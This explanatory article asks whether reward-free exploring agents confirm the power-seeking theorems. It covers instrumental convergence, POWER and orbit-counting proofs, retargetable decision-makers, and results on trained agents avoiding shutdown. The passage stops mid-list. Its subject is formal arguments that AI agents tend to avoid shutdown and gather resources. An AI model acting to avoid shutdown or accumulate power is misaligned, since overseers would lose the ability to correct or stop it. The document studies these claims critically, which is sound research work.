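# Do agents that explore without reward confirm the power-seeking theorems?

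## Agents that explore without reward, and the claim they are said to test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The agent usually receives an extrinsic reward, which comes from a task, such as the score in a video game. Researchers also train agents without the task reward, a practice called reward-free exploration. These agents receive only an intrinsic reward, a bonus that they compute from their own experience, for example for reaching a screen they have never seen.

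A separate body of work, part philosophy and part mathematics, claims that staying alive and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals should tend to do both. Agents that explore without reward seem like a natural test of this claim, since they get no reward for surviving or gathering resources. Whether they do test it depends on how they compute their exploration bonus and on the claim's exact assumptions.

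### States, actions, reward and discounting

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

In a game with five places, an agent starts in a hall and can go left or right. Left leads to a ledge with a coin worth 4 points, and every action from the ledge leads into a pit. The pit gives no points and has no exit, which makes it a terminal state. Right leads to a garden with two plots, each worth 1 point per step the agent spends there. The agent can stay on a plot or cross to the other, but it cannot return to the hall.

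The better direction depends on the discount rate, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward that comes t steps later by γ to the power t. Going left is then worth 4, and going right is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 the garden is worth 2, so going left for the coin is better. At γ = 0.9 the garden is worth 10, and the optimal policy, the one that no other policy beats, goes right. The two directions are worth the same at γ = 0.75. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that a larger discount rate puts more weight on future reward relative to immediate reward.

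When the player dies in a video game, the game usually starts again from the beginning, which is a reset. The learning algorithm may also receive an end-of-episode signal, which tells it that the game is over and makes it count no reward from later games. The pit works as a terminal state only if the algorithm receives that signal. Otherwise the pit leads back to the hall, and the agent can fetch the coin again and again, for 4 points every three steps against the garden's 3. Going left is then better at every discount rate. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn of this loophole in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They note that an agent that counts points across games could take a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat. How bad it is for the agent to die therefore depends partly on whether the algorithm's designers let it count reward from later games.

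### How an agent can learn without a task reward

Researchers use intrinsic reward because task rewards are often rare or missing, and an agent that acts at random seldom finds them. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, add that exploration can teach skills that become useful later. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 intrinsic objectives into one learning system and sorted them into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error or uncertainty, entropy objectives reward visits to rarely seen states, and competency objectives reward actions with reliably distinguishable outcomes. The four bonuses most relevant here come from the curiosity and entropy families.

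#### Prediction error

In the version of Pathak and colleagues, a network predicts what the next screen will be like, given the current screen and the agent's action. The bonus is the size of its mistake:

bonus = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a short numerical summary of the screen, and η is a scaling factor. As the network trains on what the agent has seen, familiar situations become predictable and their bonus shrinks, so the agent must go elsewhere to get a larger one.

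The bonus depends on which features the network has to predict. If it had to predict raw pixels, leaves moving in a breeze would yield a bonus forever, though they have nothing to do with the agent. Pathak and colleagues therefore train a second network to guess, from two successive screens, which action the agent took. Features learned for this task need not encode the leaves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used the same basic method and compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, the output of a fixed random network, the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them), and the action-guessing features.

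Real randomness remains a weakness. A network cannot learn to predict television static, so an agent that can watch static may keep collecting its bonus by doing so. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

#### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, drops the prediction of the future altogether. It uses two networks, both of which take the current screen x as input. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network g trains to copy the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

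bonus = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small on screens that resemble the training data and large on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues, who introduced the method, point out that the causes of prediction error include scarce data, randomness in the game, and a model too weak to make the prediction. Only the first is useful for exploration. RND avoids the other two because its target is a fixed function of the screen that the predictor can represent. The bonus also does not depend on the action that brought the agent to the screen.

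#### Expected information gain

Plan2Explore, an agent that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) present in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, aims at experience from which it can learn the most. Write h for the features of the next screen, s for the current state, a for the action and w for the unknown parameters of the game's true dynamics. The expected information gain is

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

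where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about what comes next. The second is the part that would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly. Television static has a great deal of both, so the difference is small and the static earns little.

Plan2Explore cannot compute this quantity exactly. It trains K predictors (five in the original experiments) from different starting weights, and uses the variance of their forecasts as the bonus:

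bonus = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (forecast of predictor k − average forecast)²

Where data is plentiful the predictors converge on the same forecast, and where it is scarce they disagree. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train a world model, a network that predicts how the game unfolds, on all experience so far.
2. Train the K predictors on the same experience.
3. Train the exploration policy on sequences imagined by the world model, with disagreement as the reward.
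4. Run the policy in the real game and add what happens to the stored experience.

In the third step, Plan2Explore heads for situations where it expects its predictors to disagree. This sets it apart from ordinary curiosity methods, in which the agent computes how novel a situation was only after reaching it.

#### State entropy

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study objectives that depend only on how often a policy visits each state. If d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, with later visits discounted, the state entropy is

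H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

and it is largest when the agent visits all states equally often. The five-place game gives a feel for the numbers, if one takes long-run shares and logarithms to base 2. An agent that lies in the pit forever scores 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally between the two plots scores 1. If death leads to a reset, an agent that keeps going round from hall to ledge to pit scores log 3, about 1.58 bits. On this measure, repeated death beats the garden.

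With images, an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so counting visits is no use. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, compress each screen into a point z with n coordinates and look up its k nearest neighbours in a batch of stored experience:

bonus = log(1 + average of ‖z − neighbour‖ⁿ)

A point far from its neighbours lies in a thinly visited region and earns more.

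None of these formulas contains a term for staying alive or for owning anything, so if an agent does either, it must be because of how the bonus interacts with the game. An intrinsic reward is still a reward, and it favours some states over others. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that a high bonus does not guarantee that the agent learns as much as it could. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ring, or switch on a display of random digits and colours. Several standard objectives favour the display.

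### Atari, Crafter and Minecraft

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 home console games, all made to challenge human players. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles and needs keys to open doors. The score normally serves as the extrinsic reward, but in reward-free experiments researchers hide it from the learning algorithm and use it only to evaluate the result. Some of these studies also include Super Mario Bros., a Nintendo game in which the player runs and jumps through a series of levels.

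Crafter is a survival game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only a small patch around itself. An inventory below that patch shows its health, food, water and rest, and the materials and tools it carries, so picking up a stone changes the agent's observation.

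Food, water and rest run down over time. The player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes and sleeping somewhere safe. When any of the three reaches zero, health falls. Zombies on the grassland and skeletons in the caves also do damage, with more zombies at night, and lava kills the player. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner stresses that an agent could often survive in many earlier environments by doing nothing, whereas in Crafter it has to work to stay alive.

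Materials and tools form a technology tree. The player builds a table from wood and, beside it, can turn more wood into a pickaxe, which is needed to mine stone. The player can then use stone to build a furnace. With a table and a furnace nearby, the player can combine wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine a diamond. The agent has 17 actions, including moving, sleeping, interacting with whatever is in front of it, and a separate action for each object or tool.

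Crafter records 22 achievements:

- collecting coal, diamond, iron, stone, wood, a sapling and a drink
- placing a stone, a table, a furnace and a plant
- making a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron
- eating a cow and eating a plant
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton
- waking up after sleep

The ordinary benchmark gives an agent +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, subtracts 0.1 for every health point lost and adds 0.1 for every point regained. A second benchmark withholds this reward, so agents must learn from intrinsic objectives. Both allow one million steps and measure the success rate, which is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked a given achievement at least once. A geometric mean combines the 22 rates into a single score, so that a rare success at something hard counts for more than a small gain at something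 easy. Repeating an achievement within an episode doesn't raise its success rate, so an agent that picks up one piece of coal does as well on that achievement as one that builds up a stock. The game also keeps exact inventory counts, which researchers can see but agents are not allowed to see.

Minecraft, the commercial game that inspired Crafter, is far larger. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a three-dimensional world of one-metre blocks with more than 350 crafting recipes, in which the player must also find food and stay safe. Much research has focused on obtaining a diamond, with rewards for 12 milestones, from a log to the diamond. In the research version that *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) used, an episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, when it dies, or after 18,000 steps, about fifteen minutes of play.

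### The instrumental convergence thesis

Something has instrumental value for an agent if it is a means to a further goal, and final value if the agent pursues it for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

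Bostrom gives self-preservation as one example. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Another example is acquiring resources, since even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. But Bostrom adds that agents that can't easily get or use resources may find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. He mainly has in mind a hypothetical superintelligence, which would be far more capable than a network that plays Breakout.

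Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid terminal states. The theorems therefore cover survival, in the sense of avoiding a terminal state, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies accumulate resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) remarks that they offer no extended argument for this step.

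### Where the two literatures meet

A single sentence in Turner and colleagues' survey of related work links the theorems to the exploring agents. Straight after quoting Bostrom's thesis, they give the example of Atari games, where avoiding virtual death is instrumental both for completing the game and for optimising curiosity. They cite the large-scale curiosity study by Burda and colleagues, which reported that agents avoid dying even though they receive neither a task reward nor an end-of-episode signal.

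The example has the form that Bostrom's thesis requires, since the same means serves two different goals. Turner and colleagues use it to illustrate convergence, and their proofs don't depend on it. Treating it as evidence for the theorems is a further step. That step is debatable because the theorems concern optimal policies, fixed reward functions and terminal states, while the agents in the study followed learned policies, received a bonus that changed as they learned, and returned to the start when they died.

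Does the behaviour of such agents confirm the theorems, or do the exploration bonus and the design of the games explain it? When an agent in Crafter gathers wood and stone without being rewarded for it, how could one measure its acquisition of resources separately from its skill at the game?

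## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues study what optimal policies look like when one knows an environment's rules but not its reward function. They take a Markov decision process without a reward function or a fixed discount rate, compare two states or two actions, and count how many reward functions favour each. They can do this because a policy's value splits into a part that depends only on the environment and a part that depends only on the reward.

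### Options as visit distributions

The environment's part is the visit distribution. It lists how often a policy will visit each state x from a given starting state, with later visits discounted:

f(x) = Σ γᵗ · (probability of being in x after t steps)

In the five-place game of the previous section, an agent that goes left from the hall makes 1 visit to the hall, γ visits to the ledge and γ²/(1 − γ) visits to the pit, where it remains. To get the value of a policy, one multiplies the visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up:

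V = Σ f(x) · R(x)

F(s) is the set of all visit distributions the agent can bring about from state s, and Turner and colleagues treat this set as the agent's options. In the pit, the set has one member. In the garden, the agent can stay on its plot, cross over and stay on the other, or go back and forth. Going back and forth is never the single best choice, whatever reward each plot gives. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can leave them out of their results.

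### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they choose a distribution of reward functions, find the best value that the agent could obtain from s under each one, written V*(s, γ), and take an average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

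The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a terminal state that represents shutdown, or it can enter a left or a right room. It can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance state and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of the further states or cross to the other. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them, and if it moves to the other it must come straight back. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

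- **Shutdown:** the agent collects the same reward forever, so V* = R/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to the average of a single draw. POWER is 1/2.
- **Either state of the right room:** the agent goes to whichever state pays more and stays there, so the formula reduces to the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw lies below x with probability x², which gives an average of 2/3.
- **The state of the left room where the agent can stay:** POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The neighbouring state may pay more, but the agent can be there only every other step.

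If the agent could move in one step to any of n states and stay there, its POWER would be n/(n + 1). The second state adds 1/6, while the hundredth adds only about 0.0001.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so power-seeking is always relative to an alternative. Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reversible move can change POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This limit is close to zero for a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1. Large differences therefore require steps that the agent cannot easily reverse, and dying is the clearest example.

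### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. If shutdown were the only state that ever carried a reward, it would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore rearrange rewards to get results that hold whatever reward distribution one starts from.

The orbit of a reward function consists of all the reward functions that one obtains by changing which states receive which rewards. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit in the same way. When Turner and colleagues write

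X ≥most Y

they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. Ties count for neither side. They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit.

The five-place game is small enough to check every case by hand. Its five rewards, a 4, two 1s and two 0s, can be arranged in 30 ways. Suppose the agent always enters the garden on the same plot. At γ = 0.5, where the original arrangement favours the coin, going right is strictly better in 15 arrangements and going left in 13, with 2 ties. At γ = 0.9, the counts are 19 and 10, with one tie. So "most" can mean a narrow margin, and any particular reward function may belong to the minority.

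Going right always gets at least as many votes as going left, whatever rewards one starts with. If left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the ledge's reward with the first plot's and the pit's reward with the second plot's makes right strictly better. After the swap, an agent that goes right, crosses at once to the second plot and stays there earns exactly what it used to earn by going left. Going left now earns what crossing and staying used to earn, which was less. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so each reward function that favours left is paired with a different one that favours right.

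The argument would not work in the other direction, because an agent that goes right can also stay on the first plot from the moment it arrives, and no option on the left corresponds to that. Turner and colleagues say that the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that one can swap pairs of states so that every visit distribution on the left becomes one available on the right. Their results all depend on copies of this kind.

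### More options, more POWER

Proposition 6.6 compares two states. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated part of F(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

In the running example, the states of the right room therefore have more POWER than the lasting state of the left room, and all of these states have more than shutdown. Turner and colleagues point out that these rankings hold only pair by pair. The reward functions that rank the left room above shutdown need not be the ones that rank the right room above the left.

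Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It requires that the visit distributions of policies that take a contain a copy of those of policies that take a′. Two conclusions then follow, each with its own further condition:

1. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions of reward.
2. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P is the probability that the action is optimal.

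Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The second formalizes the claim that keeping options open tends to be optimal. It applies to the choice between the ledge and the garden, and to that between the left and right rooms. Turner and colleagues also suggest that it explains why an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase straight away, since the robot can't restore it later.

Proposition 6.9 applies to shutdown less often than one might expect. An agent that shuts down stays in the same state from the next step onwards. The proposition applies only if the agent's other options contain a copy of this, which requires another state that it can reach in one step and stay in. Neither room in the running example has such a state, because the agent must first pass through an entrance. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the theorem as ranking the left room above shutdown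 at every discount rate. This claim is stronger than Proposition 6.9, and a simple counterexample refutes it. Suppose one state has a reward of −1 and all others have 0. Shutdown beats going left if the penalty falls on the left entrance or on the left-hand state where the agent can stay. Going left beats shutdown only if the penalty falls on the shutdown state. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is therefore better for two placements of the penalty, and going left is better for one.

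### Avoiding a terminal state

Turner and colleagues' general result about survival concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. In this limiting case, γ = 1, only the agent's long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Rewards it collects before settling into that pattern make no difference. One such pattern is to stay in a single state forever, and a state that allows this is called a 1-cycle.

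Corollary 6.14 requires that the agent can reach at least two different 1-cycles from s. For any one of them, call it x,

P(some pattern other than staying in x is optimal) ≥most P(staying in x is optimal).

If the agent can also reach a third 1-cycle, the reverse inequality fails. The proof again swaps rewards, this time between x and another state where the agent could stay.

The corollary applies to death and to any other state where an agent can stay forever. For most reward functions, a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room has something better to do than idle on that exact spot, though it may well pass through it. A terminal state differs because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent whose best long-run pattern lies elsewhere must avoid it altogether.

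Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. They keep the game's dynamics, discard its score, and treat death as entering a terminal state that shows the final screen. In their example, a ghost is to the left, so going left leads to immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns reachable. Not going left is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

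The patterns the agent can still reach include other final screens, each a separate terminal state. The corollary therefore implies that the agent has a reason to avoid this death now, so that it can choose among more endings later. It does not imply that the agent will try to live as long as possible.

The same reasoning extends to a choice between two actions. Suppose the actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal.

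### Where the results stop

The theorems hold for environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes completely, and for rewards that depend on the state. Crafter doesn't meet these conditions because it restricts the agent's view. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but leave partial observation and imperfect policies to future work.

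The theorems also require a strict symmetry. One set of options must contain an exact copy of the other, not just more options, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the match. Where neither set contains a copy of the other, the theorems don't apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which treats power in an abstract framework of decision trees, finds a similar limit. It defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but notes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, the idea is likely to be more predictive where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

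Corollary 6.14 holds at a discount rate of γ = 1, while practical algorithms use values somewhat below 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues have no corresponding result about which actions are optimal at those values.

An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent can go north or north-east. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, the average of the best of two. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3. The state to the north gives access to every lasting option available to the north-east and one more,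 but it is a detour to the shared options. North is therefore optimal only when the extra option is the most valuable. POWER is an average, so a large gain under a minority of reward functions can raise it, but the size of that gain does not affect how often the action is optimal.

Another appendix shows why what the agent has learned matters. The agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions and begins by moving to a left or a right state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, two of the actions each lead to a different ending, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can choose among three endings on the right and two on the left, so the right has more POWER. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, which leaves it one ending on the right and two on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore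 define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward function instead of the optimal one. By that measure, the agent seeks power by going left until it has explored enough, and by going right afterwards.

Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, though they acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some than others. Critics reply that we can learn little about any actual agent from such counts.

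### The conjecture about resources

None of these results is about resources. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the results to conjecture, without proof, that optimal policies would accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

Proving a version of this claim would first require describing resources in terms of states, for instance by letting each state record what the agent is carrying. The proof would then have to show that the agent's options with a certain resource contain a copy of its options without it. This is plausible where the agent can ignore what it carries, but less plausible where carrying one thing leaves no room for another, or where the agent had to use up something else to get the resource.

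Two of the results above would still be obstacles. The detour example shows that a state with more POWER may not be worth the trip. And the limit on reversible moves is tightest at the discount rates that the conjecture is about. If the agent can pick up a coin and put it down again, then having the coin adds at most 1 − γ to its POWER when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01. A resource can make a large difference to a far-sighted agent's POWER only if the opportunity to get it may disappear. An optimal agent may still collect a resource that it could have collected later, but the explanation is then that its particular goal requires it.

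### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and only two give death the highest utility. An agent that maximises utility therefore survives in the other four.

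Other decision rules give similar counts. The table covers an agent that minimises utility, a Boltzmann agent and a satisficer. The Boltzmann agent chooses each ending with a probability proportional to e raised to that ending's utility, and the satisficer picks at random among endings with a utility of at least 3. Each row represents two of the six orders, which differ only in that the cherry and the apple are swapped.

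| Utility of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann agent's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | survives | dies | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The minimiser and the Boltzmann agent also favour survival in four cases out of six. The satisficer favours it in two and is evenly split in the other four. Even an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random survives two times out of three. This agent must still be able to carry out its choice, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

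Each of these rules can be redirected, or at least already leans towards the larger set of endings. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its decision rule has the parameter θ, which might be a reward function. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose n different rearrangements do this, all of them yield parameters that the rule allows, and no two of them ever yield the same parameter. Then, by Theorem 3.6, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. The proof repeats the swapping argument, but matches each θ that favours A with n parameters that favour B instead of one.

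This shows that larger sets of options produce larger majorities, which the 2021 paper had left open. If going right offers 500 copies of the options on the left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always takes the same action, whatever its parameter, because such a rule is not retargetable away from that action.

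Retargetability can favour survival or work against it, depending on what the rewards are assigned to. In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down. If the parameter assigns rewards to the actions themselves, and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, it will choose one of the four fatal actions under most rearrangements of the rewards. If the parameter assigns rewards to later situations, most of which the agent can reach only by staying alive, it will tend to climb down.

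### What the argument requires of a learning agent

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether an agent will leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. They let the reward depend only on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the room, because the player can then have different scores, items and positions. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the others by a factor of n, an agent that finds the screen with the highest reward will leave under at least n times as many reward functions as it will stay under.

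Such reward functions would mostly look like random noise, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more natural kind, which adds up fixed weights for the keys, swords, torches and amulets in the player's inventory. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. When the weights are positive, reward functions of this kind favour leaving by at least three to one.

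These figures assume an agent that can find the best ending. For a learning algorithm, everything depends on how well it explores:

- DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm for Atari games, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in its basic form. It never picked up the first key, which the player needs to get out. A reward for a sword in another room can have no effect on what DQN learns, so no rearrangement of the weights will make it leave.
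- An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can learn to fetch a sword. If some set of weights leads it to stay and take the key, swapping the weights of key and sword will send it out.
- Go-Explore, which can solve the game, should be more retargetable still, since it can discover more of the possible inventories and find its way back to them.

Turner and Tadepalli inferred DQN's failure from published scores and expected Go-Explore to succeed because it explores well, but they trained no agents to check either claim. Their only fully proved result about a learning process concerns a much simpler problem, in which an agent chooses among five actions in each of 100 trials. It usually repeats the best action so far but tries another with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the chance that it never tries the best action is at most about 8%, which is low enough for the agent to favour the group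 of four actions over the remaining one by four to one.

The analysis of the learning algorithms also excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because rearranging its values doesn't change it. Turner and Tadepalli note that without a reward signal, learned policies tend to stay in the first room. In their account, the algorithm must already be able to explore, and the reward for items determines how the agent uses that ability. They add that they don't see how to apply their main theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

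### Goals compatible with training

The agent may also not adopt reward as its goal. Training uses reward to change the network that selects actions, and the resulting network may pursue something else that happened to coincide with reward. To account for this, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in each state it visited during training.

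Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal, drawn at random from this set, and then place it in a new situation where one action shuts it down. None of the states the agent can now reach, including shutdown, occurred in training. Swapping these states' rewards therefore keeps the goal compatible with training, which allows another swapping argument.

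Let the agent collect the reward of the shutdown state once, and let v be the discounted number of visits it could make to some other state by returning to it again and again. All rewards are zero or more. The proof has three steps:

1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least v times the reward of the other state.
2. If v is greater than 1, shutdown must therefore have the higher reward of the two.
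3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward v times by staying active, or the lower one once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

The discount rate γ must be high enough for v to exceed 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the other state and ten more for each return, γ must be above about 0.93. If n states meet the requirement, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is at least 90% of those goals with 9 such states, and at least 99% with 99.

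Whereas an agent in one of Turner and colleagues' terminal states keeps collecting the same reward forever, Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown as the end of all reward. Since rewards in their model are never negative, the agent cannot gain by shutting down early. If the new situation brought only penalties, the agent could escape them by shutting down, and the proof would fail.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions as topics for future work: the agent learns a goal, each compatible goal is equally likely, the environment is finite, rewards are not negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state from training.

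## Whether an exploration objective falls under the theorems

The proofs move rewards from state to state while the environment stays the same, so the theorems cover an exploration bonus only if each state's reward is a fixed number. This restriction holds even though Turner and colleagues list intrinsic motivation among the things an observer may not know about an agent's reward function, which suggests that the theorems cover exploration bonuses in general.

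*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) defines an intrinsic reward as any reward signal that depends on the agent's policy or on the environment's transition probabilities, and calls every other reward extrinsic. By that definition, the theorems cover only extrinsic rewards.

### A bonus that wears off

Burda and colleagues point out that an exploration bonus has to change during training, because novelty wears off. In their curiosity agents, the network that predicts the next screen keeps improving, and if the agent also learns its features, those shift too. Even with fixed features, the bonus changes as the prediction network improves.

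For example, suppose each visit to a plot in the five-place game's garden gives a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that plot so far, including the current one. Over four steps, an agent that stays on one plot receives about 2.78 (1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50), while an agent that goes back and forth receives about 3.41 (1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.71). The bonus therefore leads the agent to go back and forth, a dominated option that no fixed reward on the two plots could make strictly best.

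In a small, fully observed game, the theorems would apply to an exploration bonus frozen at some moment in training. Random network distillation with frozen weights, for example, assigns each screen a fixed value. But an optimal policy for the frozen bonus keeps returning to the screens with the largest prediction error, while a real agent stops returning because the error shrinks as it trains on those screens.

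Waiting until the bonus stops changing does not help much either. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics. If the bonus is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good. Other bonuses may never settle. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict from its stored experience. An analysis of a simplified version found no stable equilibrium that the agent could easily reach, so the states it visits keep changing.

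The theorems' general result about survival raises another difficulty because it concerns average reward over an unlimited future. In their example of the machine with an alarm, Viteri and colleagues show that a count bonus like the one above has an infinite total and an average of zero per step under every policy, so all policies tie on both measures. The same is true of the pit and the garden, because the bonus shrinks towards zero whether the agent keeps seeing the pit or the two plots.

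### Adding the history to the state

A standard way to turn the bonus into a fixed function is to add the visit counts, or whatever other statistics it depends on, to the state. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces this method with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. The reward seems to change at random if the agent cannot tell which kind of step it is on, but it becomes a fixed function once the state includes that information. In the same way, the bonus is a fixed function of the enlarged state, and the best policies for the enlarged problem are also best for the original one.

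The repair helps agents learn. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave agents the same count bonus with and without the added information. The agents that had the information generally covered more of three mazes and of a large three-dimensional map. The drawback they mention is that the agent has to deal with more states.

For the theorems, the enlarged state has a different cost, since they depend on copies of one set of options inside another. Whether such copies exist now depends on what the state records. The five-place game allows at least three versions:

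- **The state records which places the agent has already visited.** The five places become nine states, because a new pit, for example, is now a different state from a familiar one. Going left leads through the ledge and the new pit to the familiar pit. Going right can lead through the first plot and the new second plot to the familiar second plot, so the right still contains a copy of the left. Proposition 6.9 applies, and going right wins or ties the vote in every orbit.
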